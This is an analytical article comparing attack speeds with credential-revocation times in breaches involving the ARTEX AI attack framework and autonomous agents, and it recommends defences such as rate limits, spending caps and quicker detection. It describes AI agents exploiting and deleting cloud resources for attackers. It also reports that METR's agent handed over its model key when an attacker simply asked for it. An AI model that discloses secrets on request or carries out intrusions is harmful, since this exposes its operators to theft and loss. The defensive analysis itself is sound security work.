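In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). The FBI also said that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

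Microsoft gives the same time for an attack by a group it calls Storm-0940, described in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), so the two figures may refer to the same intrusion. The group guessed passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts and caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, which even a crude alarm should detect. This attack was slower than the five-minute case and easier to detect, because the agent in that case signed in with a valid secret and would not have set off an alarm for failed sign-ins.

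Google has seen attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. The intruder on AWS's decoy took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. Nobody tries to interrupt an intruder on a decoy, so that run shows the intruder's pace, but not how long a real owner would have had to respond.

Columbus Post describes a similar pace in an ARTEX case that Cloudflare investigated in 2026. In one hour, an attacker with a stolen token made about 400 requests to copy databases, or one every nine seconds. Cloudflare did not confirm whether any of them returned data. The token worked from any address and had no rate limit. A limit of ten such requests an hour would have blocked about 390 of them before anyone read an alert.

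### Hours of searching and minutes of deletion

One attack suggests that defenders have the best chance to respond while an intruder is still exploring, before the destruction begins. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who controlled two software identities in a victim's Microsoft cloud account. The attacker used one to explore the account for about 15.5 hours, completing more than 300 operations, then used the other to make more than 150 attempts to destroy resources or collect credentials in 35 minutes. The main burst of deletion lasted about seven minutes and removed most of the targeted storage accounts.

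An alert at the start of the deletions would have come too late for a person to act on. Revoking the identity might not have worked in time either, because Microsoft warns that revocation can take up to 15 minutes to take effect for user accounts, and the deletions took less time than that. But the victim could have stopped the attack during the 15.5 hours of exploration, even with a slow response, if something had flagged the exploration as unusual.

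During the deletions, locks on some resources and a setting that protects stored data from deletion blocked part of the attack without anyone having to react. An operator can set up the same protections for anything its agents could delete.

Microsoft found that the secret for one of the two identities had appeared in a public discussion on GitHub, but it couldn't confirm that the attacker had used the secret to get in.

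### Barracuda and the stolen model keys

*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* briefly mentions an intrusion "at Barracuda", a security company. It began with an unused cloud key and spread through other systems and tokens to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. The article doesn't make clear whether Barracuda was the victim or investigated the attack for a customer, and it doesn't say when access was revoked, so the case supports only a rough conclusion. Like the Cloudflare intrusion, it started with a credential that the owner could have deleted without disrupting anything. If revocation began only at detection, someone had to end access in about ten accounts instead of one.

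Thieves who want only free model access leave a clearer trail, because the owner eventually gets a bill. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost a model key in an attack close to a true hijack. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed control page for one of METR's agents and got the agent to reveal its key by asking for it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR valued at about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. A daily cap of $1,000 would have limited the loss over the same period to about $21,000.

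The fastest response in any of these cases also involved model access. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a network of hijacked machines that used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. Even a response within a day can be expensive. In other cases Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst case, they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

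### Comparing the two sides

The following table puts the attack and response times together, from shortest to longest.

| Time | What took that long | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | From a search on GitHub to the theft of data | Attack |
| 7 minutes | The main deletions in the Microsoft cloud account | Attack |
| Under 10 minutes | From a stolen key to administrator rights, in the break-in that Sysdig investigated | Attack |
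| 15 minutes | From a compromised account to deep access, in Google's case | Attack |
| Under 3 hours | From initial targeting to privileged access | Attack |
| Under 13 hours | From one Hugging Face server to control of several groups of servers | Attack |
| About 24 hours | Until someone revoked the leaked model credentials | Response |
| 44 hours | Until detection in the Barracuda case | Response |
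| 7 days | OpenAI's signing key | Response |
| 9 days | OpenAI's shared login | Response |
| At most 10 days | Two Hugging Face credentials | Response |
| 10 days | Cloudflare's missed credentials | Response |
| 12 days | Drift's Salesforce tokens | Response |
| About 19 days | Drift's email tokens | Response |
| About 3 weeks | METR's model key | Response |

Every attack time is shorter than every response time. The median of the eight cut-off times that end in a revocation is about ten days.

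This comparison makes responding look more hopeless than it is, because an attack time runs to the first theft or the first powerful access, while a response time runs until all access has ended. Even a slow response prevents some of the harm when the attacker wants more than one thing. The thief in the Drift case was still exporting records on the eleventh day, and Cloudflare's intruder was active for ten days. If Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the Drift tokens after one day, they would have been too late for the first victims but would have cut off most of the period of theft.

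The dates also roughly separate the time taken to notice misuse from the time taken to respond. Cloudflare took nine days to notice the misuse and one to end it. OpenAI took six days to notice that its signing key was in use and about one to respond. In late June, it had an alert within a day but took another eight days to act. The time a revocation takes to spread adds little to delays this long. In Leon's test, the slowest revocation of a Google API key took 23 minutes to take effect, which would be 0.2% of a seven-day cut-off time. Faster revocation protocols will become valuable only once operators notice misuse and decide what to do within about an hour.

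Routine office procedures alone can delay the response to a leaked key by days. GitGuardian argues that a company will respond too slowly if it puts each leaked key through a request queue and applies the fix in a weekly maintenance slot. Even if someone noticed the leak immediately, a key leaked at a random time would wait an average of three and a half days for that slot.

A single thief can also leave thousands of owners with credentials to revoke. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who planned, built and ran an automated campaign that collected thousands of other companies' credentials in less than six hours. Google separately found a server used to sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Nobody can revoke such a collection in one step, because the secrets belong to many owners and come from many issuers.

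### Whether detection will get easier

AI attackers are often easy to spot for now, which matters because detection takes up so much of the delay. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar conclusion about such tools in general. Defenders can look for one source that signs in as several applications, or one application that suddenly asks for tokens to several cloud services. Few legitimate programs do either, so an operator could reasonably suspend an identity automatically when either happens.

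The agency also warned that later tools may be built for stealth. Google's researchers predicted in autumn 2026 that stealthier, fully autonomous attacks would begin within three to six months. Attackers would probably have to sacrifice some speed, because speed is a large part of what makes these tools visible. An agent that spreads its requests over a week to look like an ordinary program gives the owner a week to find the leaked key. But it is also less likely to trigger an alert, so the owner would depend more on regular key replacement and short token lifetimes.

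### Why these cases aren't typical

Publicly reported cases overrepresent very fast thefts and very slow responses. News outlets covered the five-minute theft because it was fast, and the slow responses became public because the breaches did enough damage for companies to explain what had happened. When a scanner disables a leaked key within a minute and nothing happens, nobody writes a report, so the cases here leave out most of the quick, successful responses.

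The published cases also leave out the worst failures, which are breaches that nobody has noticed. These have no detection date, and the time taken to cut off access is still growing. The two omissions skew the apparent response time in opposite directions, and the published cases aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

Accounts of breaches also leave out failed attacks. The security company CrowdStrike reported that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active after breaking in at nine of them. The true number may be higher, since CrowdStrike could count only what it saw, but an account of those nine alone would make the tool look far more successful than it was.

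The victims are also unusual, because Cloudflare, OpenAI and Hugging Face employ specialists who can reconstruct an attack day by day. A company of a few hundred people may have nobody on duty at night and might never find out when the misuse began. Its response times are probably longer than those in the table, though its accounts may be less attractive to attackers.

Key issuers are best placed to calculate a typical response time. For every key that a customer revokes after a theft, the issuer can measure the time between the first request from an unfamiliar address and when the key stopped working. A large cloud or model provider could publish the median and the slowest tenth of these times each year without naming customers.
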